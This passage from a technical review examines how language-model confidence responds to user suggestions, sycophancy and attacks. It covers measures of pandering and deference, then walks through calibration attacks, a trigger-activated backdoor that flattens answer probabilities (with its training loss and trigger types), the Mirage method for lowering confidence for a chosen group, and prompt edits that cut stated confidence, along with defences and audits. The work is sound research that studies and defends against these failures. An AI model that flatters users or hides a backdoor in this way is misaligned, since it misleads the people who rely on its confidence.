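Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, were the first to study how a user's suggestion affects a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts" to two kinds of task. Models answered 3,900 exam and reasoning questions and predicted the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points on the questions and by 21 to 45 points on the predictions.

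In some prompts, the user also claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure of the suggestion. This made little difference. For every model and task, a wrong suggestion from an "80% sure" user lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points more than one from a "20% sure" user. Under Bayes' rule, the gap should be far larger. On a yes/no question, a "yes" from a user who is right only 20% of the time is evidence for "no", so a model that was 80% sure of "no" should become 94% sure. It might be reasonable for a model to treat "20% sure" as modesty instead of a probability, but even then it should discount the suggestion heavily.

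Sicilia and colleagues concluded that confidence estimates are generally robust to suggestions, because the Brier score usually stayed about the same or improved. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they refitted the conversion from raw scores to confidence for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, so confidence could be adjusted to the model's accuracy under that mix. Brier scores also improve when outcomes become more uniform. If accuracy is 50%, a confidence of 50% on every answer scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If wrong suggestions cut accuracy to 20%, a confidence of 20% on every answer scores $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The lower score is better, but the confidence still cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. When all suggestions were wrong, scores on forecasts improved by a similar amount, 0.07 to 0.10.

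The Brier skill score is a better measure. It compares the squared error of a set of confidence scores with the squared error from using the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. On the exam and reasoning questions, token-probability confidence reduced that error by only 2% to 6.5%.

Their remedy, SyRoUP, tells the conversion what kind of suggestion the user made:

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha z + \beta + \gamma_1 \cdot u + z\,(\gamma_2 \cdot u)$$

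Here $z$ is the raw score, $c$ is the corrected confidence, and $u$ records whether the user made no suggestion, a plain one, a hesitant one or a confident one. The fitted numbers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ give each kind of suggestion its own shift and slope. On forecasts, SyRoUP raised the skill score of token probability from −0.6% to 5.0% when users' stated certainty matched how often they were right. When it did not, the score rose only from −0.1% to 0.2%. A later method instead has the model generate alternative suggestions itself.

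A wrong suggestion can do more harm when it comes with an argument. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning, on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to its normal level when the user proposed only a wrong answer, by 7% when the researchers added a fallacious argument of their own, and by 34% when they added an argument taken from another model's genuine mistake. With 20 problems, the difference between 11% and 7% is probably noise, but the 34% drop is much larger. A model can check an argument, unlike a bare opinion, so it should give a bad one little weight, however fluent it is. The experiment did not measure confidence.

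Not all sycophancy involves a wrong final answer. A model may simply express more support for a claim when the user seems to believe it. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this in 18 models with 349 claims and about 11,000 prompts, and excluded prompts that supplied new evidence. Two other models read each prompt and reply and estimated the probability that its author would assign to the claim. For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

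$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = a + b\,\log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here $v$ is the probability the user seems to assign and $c$ is the probability the reply expresses. The Pander Score is the average slope $b$ times 100. A score of 0 means that the user's stance doesn't affect the replies. A score of 100 would be appropriate if the user's apparent certainty were justified by evidence the model lacked, but this is rarely the case for the public questions in this test.

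In conversation, scores for the developers' leading models ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task based on the claim, such as writing a health notice, scores ranged from +17 for Muse Spark 1.1 to +70 for GLM-5.2. The table shows what some of these scores would mean for a claim that a model gives 50% when the user is neutral.

| Pander Score | User seems 20% sure | User seems 80% sure |
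|---|---|---|
| +1 (Claude Fable 5, conversation) | 50% | 50% |
| +19 (Claude Fable 5, task) | 43% | 57% |
| +28 (GLM-5.2, conversation) | 40% | 60% |
| +70 (GLM-5.2, task) | 27% | 73% |

The two judge models ranked the tested models in almost the same order, but one judge, when used alone, gave every model a task score 6 to 34 points higher than the other did.

### Disagreement and doubt

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with Bayes' rule. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities and recorded the probability it gave to each choice, rescaled to improve calibration. A second prompt then described a fictional language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, that agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed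 with it or gave no answer. This prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it.

The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian value, in percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

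When the model could not see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect and made the model overconfident. The two errors partly cancel in an ordinary chat, where the earlier answer is visible, so the +9 for disagreement is not evidence of sound updating. With the confidence boost from seeing the answer subtracted, the model still gave disagreement twice its proper weight.

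The average of 2.58 understates how strongly the model reacted to weak advisers. It includes advisers described as always right, for whom Bayes' rule requires confidence to fall to zero, so the model cannot overreact. The researchers hid the first answer and found the initial confidence at which the model switched half the time after the adviser disagreed. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only when its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

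| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is justified below | Model switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When the model was 92% sure and a 60%-accurate adviser disagreed, its confidence should have fallen to about 88%. Instead, it changed its answer about half the time.

The first row is also the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of doubt alone. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, much like a user who asks "Are you sure?" equally often after right and wrong answers. Yet when the model's initial confidence was below 77%, it usually changed its answer if this adviser disagreed. A little of this is ordinary variation, since the model also switched in about one case in eight when it received no advice and could not see its first answer. Naming the other option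 may also have a stronger effect than a bare question would.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to disagreement in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

### Neutral follow-ups

A neutral follow-up adds no outside evidence, but it leaves the model's earlier answer in the conversation. The 21-point boost in the experiment above shows that this alone can raise confidence. But the boost depended on whose answer it was. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B that the answer came from a different model of similar size, seeing it did not make the model less likely to switch answers.

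*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same bias in six recent open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% higher confidence than identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model how likely the answer was to be right, improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

A model can also accept a false premise attributed to it. Petrov and colleagues replaced a model's reply in a conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed one of their false theorems, and then asked it for a proof. The rate of false proofs was up to 15.6 points higher than when a user proposed the theorem.

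*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether confidence keeps rising during a conversation even if every follow-up is neutral. It followed each question with four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The table gives the average change in stated confidence from the first to the fifth turn.

| Model | All questions | Factual | Technical | Open-ended |
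|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | 0 | −0.2 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 points | 0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 points | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

Only Claude's fall in confidence was statistically significant. Each model answered just 15 questions, and Claude's fall comes almost entirely from five open-ended ones. Confidence on factual questions started close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. The experiment does not support the idea that confidence steadily climbs, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

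Its calibration results are less reliable still. The paper reports that GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the five turns and interprets this as damage from the conversation, but the values in between were 0.196, 0.484 and 0.059, which show no trend. In a control condition, the researcher asked the same questions in five separate new chats, and Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 in the first to 0.005 in the second. A model cannot learn from one new chat to the next, so the drop must come from how the answers were scored or from chance. Calibration is also poorly defined for open-ended questions, which the study describes as having no single correct answer.

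### A change of belief or only of the report

When a model gives in to a user, its internal estimate of the right answer may have changed, or it may only be writing what the user seems to want. If only the written answer changes, a signal from inside the model could still reveal the original estimate. But if the estimate itself changes, every signal computed after the user's message may be wrong in the same way.

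The advice experiments are consistent with a real change in confidence. The adviser was another language model, so the model was not flattering a user. Gemma 3 12B also switched more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when its initial confidence was high, as a model weighing evidence, even badly, would. However, the experiments measured the probability of the option the model was about to write. A model that was merely complying would also give that option a high probability, so the experiments cannot distinguish a real change from compliance.

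The Pander Scores fit better with a change in what the model reports than with a change in its estimate. The user's stance had almost no effect on Claude Fable 5 in conversation but a noticeable effect when the model was asked to carry out a task. Whether the user wants to discuss a claim or print it on a notice has no bearing on its truth, so the model's estimate has no reason to differ. Sicilia and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Qwen2 72B's explanations mentioned the user's suggestion as a reason. This fits both views, because the model may be hiding the influence or its written reasoning may not reflect it.

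Some false proofs in BrokenMath also look like compliance. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements whose true originals it had failed to prove, and 21.5% of those whose originals it had proved. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only part of its sycophancy, although a model that can prove a theorem may still fail to notice that another statement contradicts it.

Separate confidence signals can move in opposite directions. Qwen3 4B stated higher confidence in its sycophantic proofs, but its token probabilities were slightly higher on average for its sound ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation: token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. User pressure could then change that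 readiness more than it changes the evidence. Yet Qwen3 4B's token-based signals were at least 9 points worse than stated confidence at detecting sycophantic proofs, so even if they preserved an estimate of correctness under pressure, it was of little practical use.

If rewarding a model for agreement during training changes its beliefs, its confidence should become less accurate even when no user suggests an answer. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident wording. Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 ordinary exam questions without any user suggestion.

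| Version of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 |

The increase of 0.006 over the original was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the "calibration collapse" in the title was feared but did not occur. After a standard correction fitted on separate questions, the model trained to agree had an ECE of 0.042, lower than the original's 0.060.

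The report-only view predicts this result, but a weak intervention would also produce it. Training was short, and Qwen3 8B had contradicted the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before training, so it may have rarely received the reward for agreeing. The confidence intervals are also consistent with a rise in ECE of several points. A test with a user's wrong suggestion in the prompt would have been closer to the situation in which sycophancy causes harm.

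## Attacks that change confidence but keep the answer

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users barely changed its calibration on ordinary questions. An attacker who targets confidence directly can do far more damage, sometimes making the confidence scores useless or misleading without changing any answers. Companies that monitor only accuracy would not notice such an attack.

### Why confidence can move while the answer stays

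A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends only on which option has the highest probability. Its confidence depends on how high that probability is, and its entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Answer | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | A | 85% | 0.59 |
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | A | 28% | 1.38 |

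The second entropy is close to the four-option maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The top option of $K$ can have any probability from just above $1/K$ to 1, so an attacker can move confidence anywhere between 25% and 100% on a four-option question.

Even temperature scaling can do this kind of damage if the temperature is extreme. A temperature of about 18 turns the first row into the second.

Flattened probabilities also make conformal prediction useless. If the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, as in the earlier example, it contains only A in the first row and all four options in the second. The larger set certainly contains the right answer, so the guarantee still holds, but the user learns nothing. Raising confidence in a wrong answer is worse, because the right option can drop out of the set.

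The answer stays the same only if the software always picks the most probable option. If it samples, it picks A 85% of the time in the first row and 28% in the second. Flattening therefore changes many answers in systems that sample, and it also lowers consistency-based confidence.

It usually takes a smaller change to the input to alter a model's confidence than to alter its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used this fact in an early attack on image classifiers. Their method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's confidence. It then shifts the pixels slightly to increase confidence if the label is wrong and to decrease it if the label is right. If the label changes, the method retries with a smaller step.

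An ordinary attack has to change the label the model gives an image, but this one does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction has higher confidence than one correct prediction. At the strongest setting, about 20% of the most confident predictions of EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, were wrong. However, the attacker has to know the true label of every image.

### The four goals of a calibration attack

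Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, distinguished four goals. In all of them, the predicted label has to stay the same.

- An under-confidence attack shrinks the predicted option's lead over the runner-up.
- An over-confidence attack pushes the predicted option's probability towards 100%.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
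- A random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 100% for each input and moves confidence to it.

The table shows what each attack would do to a calibrated model that answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, if the attack succeeded completely. The last column applies the 60% threshold of the medical chatbot in the first section.

| Attack | Confidence afterwards | ECE | AUROC | Answers above 60% |
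|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-confidence | 25% on everything | 0.55 | 0.50 | none |
| Over-confidence | 100% on everything | 0.20 | 0.50 | all, of which 20% are wrong |
| Maximum miscalibration | 25% if right, 100% if wrong | 0.80 | 0 | 20%, all wrong |
| Random confidence | evenly spread from 25% to 100% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 53%, of which 20% are wrong |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. An attack can approach 25% confidence but not reach it, because the chosen option must stay more probable than the others. Over-confidence raises ECE the least here because the model is usually right, so its confidence was already high.

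The figure for maximum miscalibration follows from a general limit. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy. Right answers are a share $q$ of the total and have a gap of $1 - 1/K$ between confidence and accuracy, while wrong answers have a gap of 1:

$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $K = 4$, this is 0.80. Mean confidence would be 40%, so the model would look underconfident on average even though it had 100% confidence in every wrong answer.

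An attack that causes a higher ECE can be easier to undo. After a complete maximum miscalibration attack, anyone who knew about it could reverse the scores and separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Random confidence scores have a much lower ECE, but no correction could make them separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Results on image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on image classifiers. In their main experiments, the attacker could see only the classifier's output probabilities and repeatedly tried small changes to the image. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that had 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

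| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.05 |
| Under-confidence | 47% | 0.54 |
| Over-confidence | almost 100% | 0.12 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50% | 0.61 |
| Random confidence | 51% | 0.56 |

The theoretical maximum for this classifier is 0.99, but the researchers limited the number of attempts per image. Half of the under-confidence attacks needed about 43 attempts or fewer.

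Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For images with about 90% confidence, lowering it by 10 points took an average of 8.5 attempts, while raising it by about 10 points took 36.5. These changes are similar in probability but not in log odds, which change by 0.8 between 90% and 80% and by 2.4 between 90% and 99%. Around 80% confidence, the two changes are closer in log odds, and the numbers of attempts were also closer, at 6.5 to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

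The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. A detector that examines the frequencies in an image separated clean CIFAR-100 images from ordinary attacked ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. It scored 0.71 on under-confidence attacks and 0.52, close to chance, on over-confidence attacks. On traffic signs, though, the same detector scored about 0.95 or higher when the attacker had full access to the classifier.

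These results do not carry over directly to text. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces at least one token. That makes it harder to adjust confidence without also changing the answer. Consistent with this, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the largest shifts in stated confidence on questions where the answer changed too. An attacker who can alter the model's weights can control confidence more finely.

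### A backdoor that flattens the probabilities

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally gives the right capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but it agrees with the user when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Testers are unlikely to find such a backdoor unless they guess the phrase.

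Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, designed a backdoor that makes the model unsure but keeps its answer, unlike the previous backdoor, which changes the answers. The attacker fine-tunes a clean, pretrained model on some questions and doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. The attack does harm only if someone uses the altered copy, perhaps after downloading it from a public site, and the prompt contains the trigger. The researchers tried three triggers.

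| Trigger | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Text | a short fixed string between the options and "Answer:" |
| Syntactic | "Answer:" becomes "The answer is" |
| Style | GPT-4 rewrites the instructions before the question in Shakespearean English |

The syntactic trigger is so ordinary that users could write it by accident. That would spread the damage but also make the backdoor easier to discover.

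Zeng and colleagues built the backdoor in three steps:

1. They had the clean model answer all the training questions and recorded its answers as the ones to keep.
2. They put the trigger into half of the questions.
3. They fine-tuned the model with a loss (the quantity that training minimises) made of two parts:

$$L = \lambda \sum_{k} u_k \log \frac{u_k}{p_k} \;-\; \log p_{\text{keep}}$$

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applies only to questions with the trigger. Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives option $k$, $u_k$ is the attacker's target for that probability, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this part. The target is the same for every option. In the four-option example, the divergence is 0.90 for the confident distribution and 0.002 for the flat one, so training pushes the model towards the flat one. The second part falls as the probability of the recorded answer,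 $p_{\text{keep}}$, rises. It preserves the model's normal behaviour and is meant to keep the same option the most probable.

The two parts conflict on questions with the trigger, because a perfectly flat distribution has no top option. In their code, the researchers used a target distribution that gives slightly more probability to the answer they wanted to preserve than to the other options.

The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four datasets covering exam knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. The main test questions came from a fifth dataset, on summarising documents. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above", so spreading probability evenly across them would bring confidence down to about 17%.

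The researchers also tested whether the backdoor worked with a prompt style that asked for step-by-step reasoning and with four-option medical exam questions, neither of which it had been trained on. The table gives the attack's success rate with the text trigger, then the change in accuracy when the trigger was present.

| Model | Main test | New prompt style | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
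| Llama 3 8B | 100%, +1.6 points | 100%, +1.4 | 100%, −3.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100%, −6.8 | 100%, −5.4 | 98.7%, −14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 100%, −11.2 | 76.8%, −5.4 | 57.2%, −2.1 |
| Yi 34B | 97.2%, +3.0 | 95.6%, −1.2 | 93.5%, −3.6 |

The syntactic and style triggers also succeeded 100% of the time on the main test, except on Yi, where they succeeded 96.4% and 93.6% of the time. For Qwen2 with the text trigger, the success rate levelled off about halfway through the first pass over the training questions, so training on roughly 1,000 questions may be enough.

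### How far answers and confidence really changed

Zeng and colleagues describe the top answer as unchanged, but their accuracy figures contradict this for some models. The text trigger lowered Qwen2's accuracy on medical questions from 63.8% to 49.0%, so at least 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong. In the main test, at least 11.2% of Mistral's answers also went from right to wrong. Even equal accuracy would not prove that the answers stayed the same, since gains and losses can cancel out.

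The syntactic and style triggers fit the description better, because they changed accuracy on the main test by at most 2 points for any model.

Flattening the probabilities is a plausible cause of the changed answers. In the four-option example, A leads by 2.8 in log score before the attack and by 0.15 after it. A disturbance of 0.6, as in the earlier typo example, would then be enough to change the answer. The more an attacker flattens the probabilities, the harder it is to keep the same option on top.

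The success rate is also a poor measure of the effect's size. The researchers calculated the share of questions on which entropy was higher with the trigger than without it, and the share on which the attacked model's conformal prediction set was larger than the original model's. They reported the lower of the two. Both rates count any increase, however small. In the four-option example, a fall in confidence from 85% to 84% raises entropy from 0.59 to 0.62, so it would count as much as a fall to 28%.

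A harmless rewording that moved entropy up or down at random would raise it on about half of the questions, so Mistral's 57.2% on medical questions is weak evidence that the backdoor still worked there. The rates near 100% show a consistent effect, and the paper's examples include large shifts, but an average change in confidence would be more informative.

Zeng and colleagues did not report calibration errors for the attacked models. If the trigger completely flattened Llama 3's probabilities in the main test, confidence would be about 17% and accuracy 64%, giving an ECE of about 0.47. The actual ECE depends on how close the model's probabilities came to the flat target.

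It is also unclear whether the backdoor would change the confidence a model states in words. Verbal confidence can be only weakly related to token probabilities, so a model could have flat probabilities and still write "95%".

Installing this backdoor requires altering the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot cannot do it. The risk is greater for organisations that download models fine-tuned by strangers or let an outside contractor do the fine-tuning. An attacker might also flatten probabilities to make a system call its most expensive model more often, which a later section examines.

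### Defences against the backdoor

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences, all on Mistral 7B with the text trigger.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further training on 2,000 new clean questions | 100% |
| ONION, which deletes words that make the text less predictable | 98% |
| Pruning, which removes 20% of the weights, those close to zero | 76.8% |

Further training probably fails because clean questions do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

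ONION uses a second language model to find words that look out of place. It might catch a string of random letters, but it would probably miss the syntactic trigger because that trigger contains only ordinary words in a natural order.

Pruning may have weakened the attack more than the attack's success rate suggests. Even if pruning cut the average rise in entropy by nine-tenths, most questions could still show some rise and would count as successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues also did not report how much pruning reduced accuracy. The experiment used one model and one trigger, so it shows that the backdoor can survive these defences but not that it usually does.

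Some newer detectors look for unusually high confidence instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConfGuard* that models with ordinary backdoors produce the attacker's chosen text with abnormally high and steady confidence. Their detector looks for runs of tokens with this pattern, and in most settings it caught nearly all attacks with very few false alarms. It would probably miss a flattening backdoor, which lowers confidence and, on multiple-choice questions, produces only a single letter.

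An operator could watch for unusually flat probabilities instead. In the six-option test, complete flattening would bring entropy close to its maximum of 1.79, and a group of prompts at that level would stand out if the model was normally confident. A more careful attacker could aim for 50% confidence, which looks less suspicious but still falls below the threshold of many systems.

### Lowering confidence for chosen groups of people

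The attacker can also be the organisation that runs the model. A lender might want to turn away a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. If its model gives low confidence for everyone in that group, the lender can send them all through a slow manual review and justify this as caution.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, built such an attack, called Mirage. It needs no trigger, because membership of the chosen group is enough to lower confidence. For inputs from that group, training pulls the model's probabilities towards this target:

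$$t_k = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for the right answer} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for every other option} \end{cases}$$

In the target distribution, the right answer's probability is higher than each other option's by $\varepsilon$. With four options and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the target is the flat distribution in this section's first table. Training is unchanged for people outside the group.

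In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. This group made up about 2% of the data. With two outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target confidence was 60%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy, targeted group | 93.6% | 93.7% |
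| ECE, everyone | 0.009 | 0.029 |

An ECE of 0.029 would still look excellent in most reports, because the untouched 98% of applicants dominate the average. The damage is easier to see in the confidence bin the attack targeted, where confidence and accuracy differed by 11 points. An auditor would therefore need to check individual bins or groups as well as the overall ECE.

In one image experiment, the researchers retrained the model to lower its confidence only on willow trees, which made up 1% of the images, yet ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Changing the confidence of 1% of images can move ECE by at most 0.02, so the retraining probably affected other images too.

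Rabanser and colleagues also proved that such tampering is always possible in a simple feed-forward network. For any box-shaped region of inputs, someone can add neurons that raise the options' scores by chosen amounts inside the region without changing any output outside it. Checking that a company ran the model it claims to run therefore can't rule out tampering, since the model itself may contain the manipulation.

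The proposed safeguard is a calibration audit. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers, and the company proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin is no larger than an agreed amount. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the auditor verify the result without seeing the model. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because models can also be badly calibrated by accident.

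The audit works only if the test cases include enough members of the affected group. A model with a secret backdoor trigger would pass, because the auditor's test cases would not contain the trigger. The proofs also take much longer to compute for larger models. They took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the loan model but 333 seconds per photograph for an image classifier far smaller than a modern language model. Rabanser and colleagues tested only image classifiers and models for tables or synthetic data, so their results show how the attack works but not how well it would work on a language model.

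### Open-ended answers

Keeping an answer the same word for word is much harder when a model writes out a full answer than when it picks a multiple-choice letter, because the most likely token has to stay the same at every position instead of just one. If each position independently had a 99% chance of this, a 100-token answer would stay the same only 37% of the time. An attacker could try to preserve only the answer's meaning, but would then need a way to check meaning during training.

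Zeng and colleagues excluded open-ended tasks for a different reason. When many texts would be acceptable, high uncertainty may reflect the range of acceptable answers rather than doubt, so it is unclear how uncertain a model should be or when an attack has succeeded.

In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) came closer to such an attack. They retrained four open models to change token entropy and other internal signals for the same written answers, which weakened detectors that use those signals to find made-up statements. But they fed the same ready-made answers to the original and retrained models, so the test does not show whether a retrained model would still write the same answer itself.

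This experiment and the uncertainty backdoor both used open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 34 billion parameters. Larger and newer models often reason at length before they answer, so altered probabilities have more chances to change the reasoning and therefore the answer.

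## Attacks that lower or raise confidence through the prompt

An attacker who cannot alter a model's weights may still be able to change part of its prompt, for instance by editing documents the model will read. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu (2025) searched for small edits that lower the confidence a model states. In their example, a lawyer uses a model to find relevant past cases and reads only those it rates with high confidence. An attacker who slightly altered the stored cases could lower the model's confidence in important ones, so that the lawyer misses them.

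### How the search chooses its edits

The search looks for the altered question with the lowest stated confidence among those that stay close to the original:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ c(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to } \text{sim}(x, \hat{x}) > 0.8$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $\hat{x}$ is the altered one, and $c$ is the confidence the model states. The similarity score compares vectors that represent the meaning of the two texts. The attacker needs only the model's written replies.

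Some of the attacks begin by ranking the words. They delete each word in turn, ask the model again, and record how far its confidence falls:

$$I_i = c(x) - c(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" Removing "scurvy" lowers its confidence to 60%, while removing "vitamin" lowers it to 85%. The attack measures each word's importance by this drop, which is 30 points for "scurvy" and 5 for "vitamin", so it edits "scurvy" first.

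| Attack | What it does to the text |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | replaces words with synonyms, most important words first |
| Character edits | misspells, splits or replaces words, most important words first |
| Mixed word edits | replaces, moves or deletes words, without ranking them |
| Repeated typos | alters about 10% of the characters in each of up to 25 rounds |

Each attack keeps an edit only if it brings confidence below the original level and passes the similarity check. It stops as soon as the model's answer changes.

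The similarity check only weakly guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. Deleting "least" from "Which of these drugs is least toxic?" reverses the question but keeps nearly all its words, so the check might accept it.

### Average effects and headline figures

The main experiments tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that require several facts).

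The synonym attack lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points. Across all questions, mean confidence fell by 5.8 points. The reduction of "up to 30%" that the study highlights comes from a single combination of model, question set, attack and answer format.

Mean confidence fell by very different amounts across the four formats. The table gives the fall for each format, averaged over both models and all three question sets.

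| What the model writes | Clean confidence | Synonyms | Mixed word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence | 84% | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning, then an answer and a confidence | 92% | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| A confidence for each step and for the answer | 70% | −11.7 | −13.4 |
| Three sampled replies with reasoning, combined | 91% | −5.9 | −7.6 |

In the per-step format, the final score is the geometric mean of the stated confidences, so one low number can pull it down. If a model gives five ratings of 90% and an edit lowers one of them to 50%, the score falls from 90% to 80%. With a single rating, the model often repeats the same high number regardless of the edit. Most of the fall in the direct format came from Llama's answers to the true-or-false questions. Excluding those answers, the synonym attack lowered confidence by less than a point.

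When the models were asked for confidence in a separate prompt, without being told that the answer was their own, mean confidence over the four attacks still fell by 8.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for GPT-3.5.

Obadinma and Zhu also ran two of the attacks on larger models. Mixed word edits lowered mean confidence by 4.7 points in Llama 3 70B, compared with about 10 points in the 8B version. Mean confidence fell by about 6 points in GPT-4o, slightly more than in GPT-3.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

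### Many answers changed as well

The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that were originally right and 35% of those that were wrong. Mixed word edits changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, these attacks often change the answer. The confidence scores before and after the attack are then for different answers, so a lower score for the new answer may be appropriate.

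Trying many edits could produce many of these changes even if the attack worked no better than random editing. If each harmless edit had a 5% chance of changing an answer, ten edits would change it at least once about 40% of the time. Checking this would require trying the same number of random edits, chosen without using confidence, and repeating the unaltered question just as often. Obadinma and Zhu did not measure how often answers change when the same question is repeated.

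Repetition matters most in the format with three sampled replies, because its score varies from run to run. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten scores will be about 4.6 points below average even without any edits. The synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence in this format by only 1.4 to 4.8 points, so chance may explain much of the effect.

Another headline figure is that attacks changed up to 100% of originally right answers. One of the cases behind it is Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA when the model reasoned before answering. The published percentages imply that only 7 of its 200 original answers were counted as right, compared with 126 when it answered directly. That 3.5% accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the software that extracted the answers probably misread many of them.

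Confidence can fall even when the answer stays the same. Obadinma and Zhu reran the mixed word edits but rejected any edit that changed the answer. Mean confidence still fell by 9.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 10 and 5 in the original attack. The original attack had a smaller effect on unchanged answers, perhaps partly because it stopped as soon as an answer changed, so the remaining questions were the ones that had resisted it.

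### Small changes in confidence are not always good

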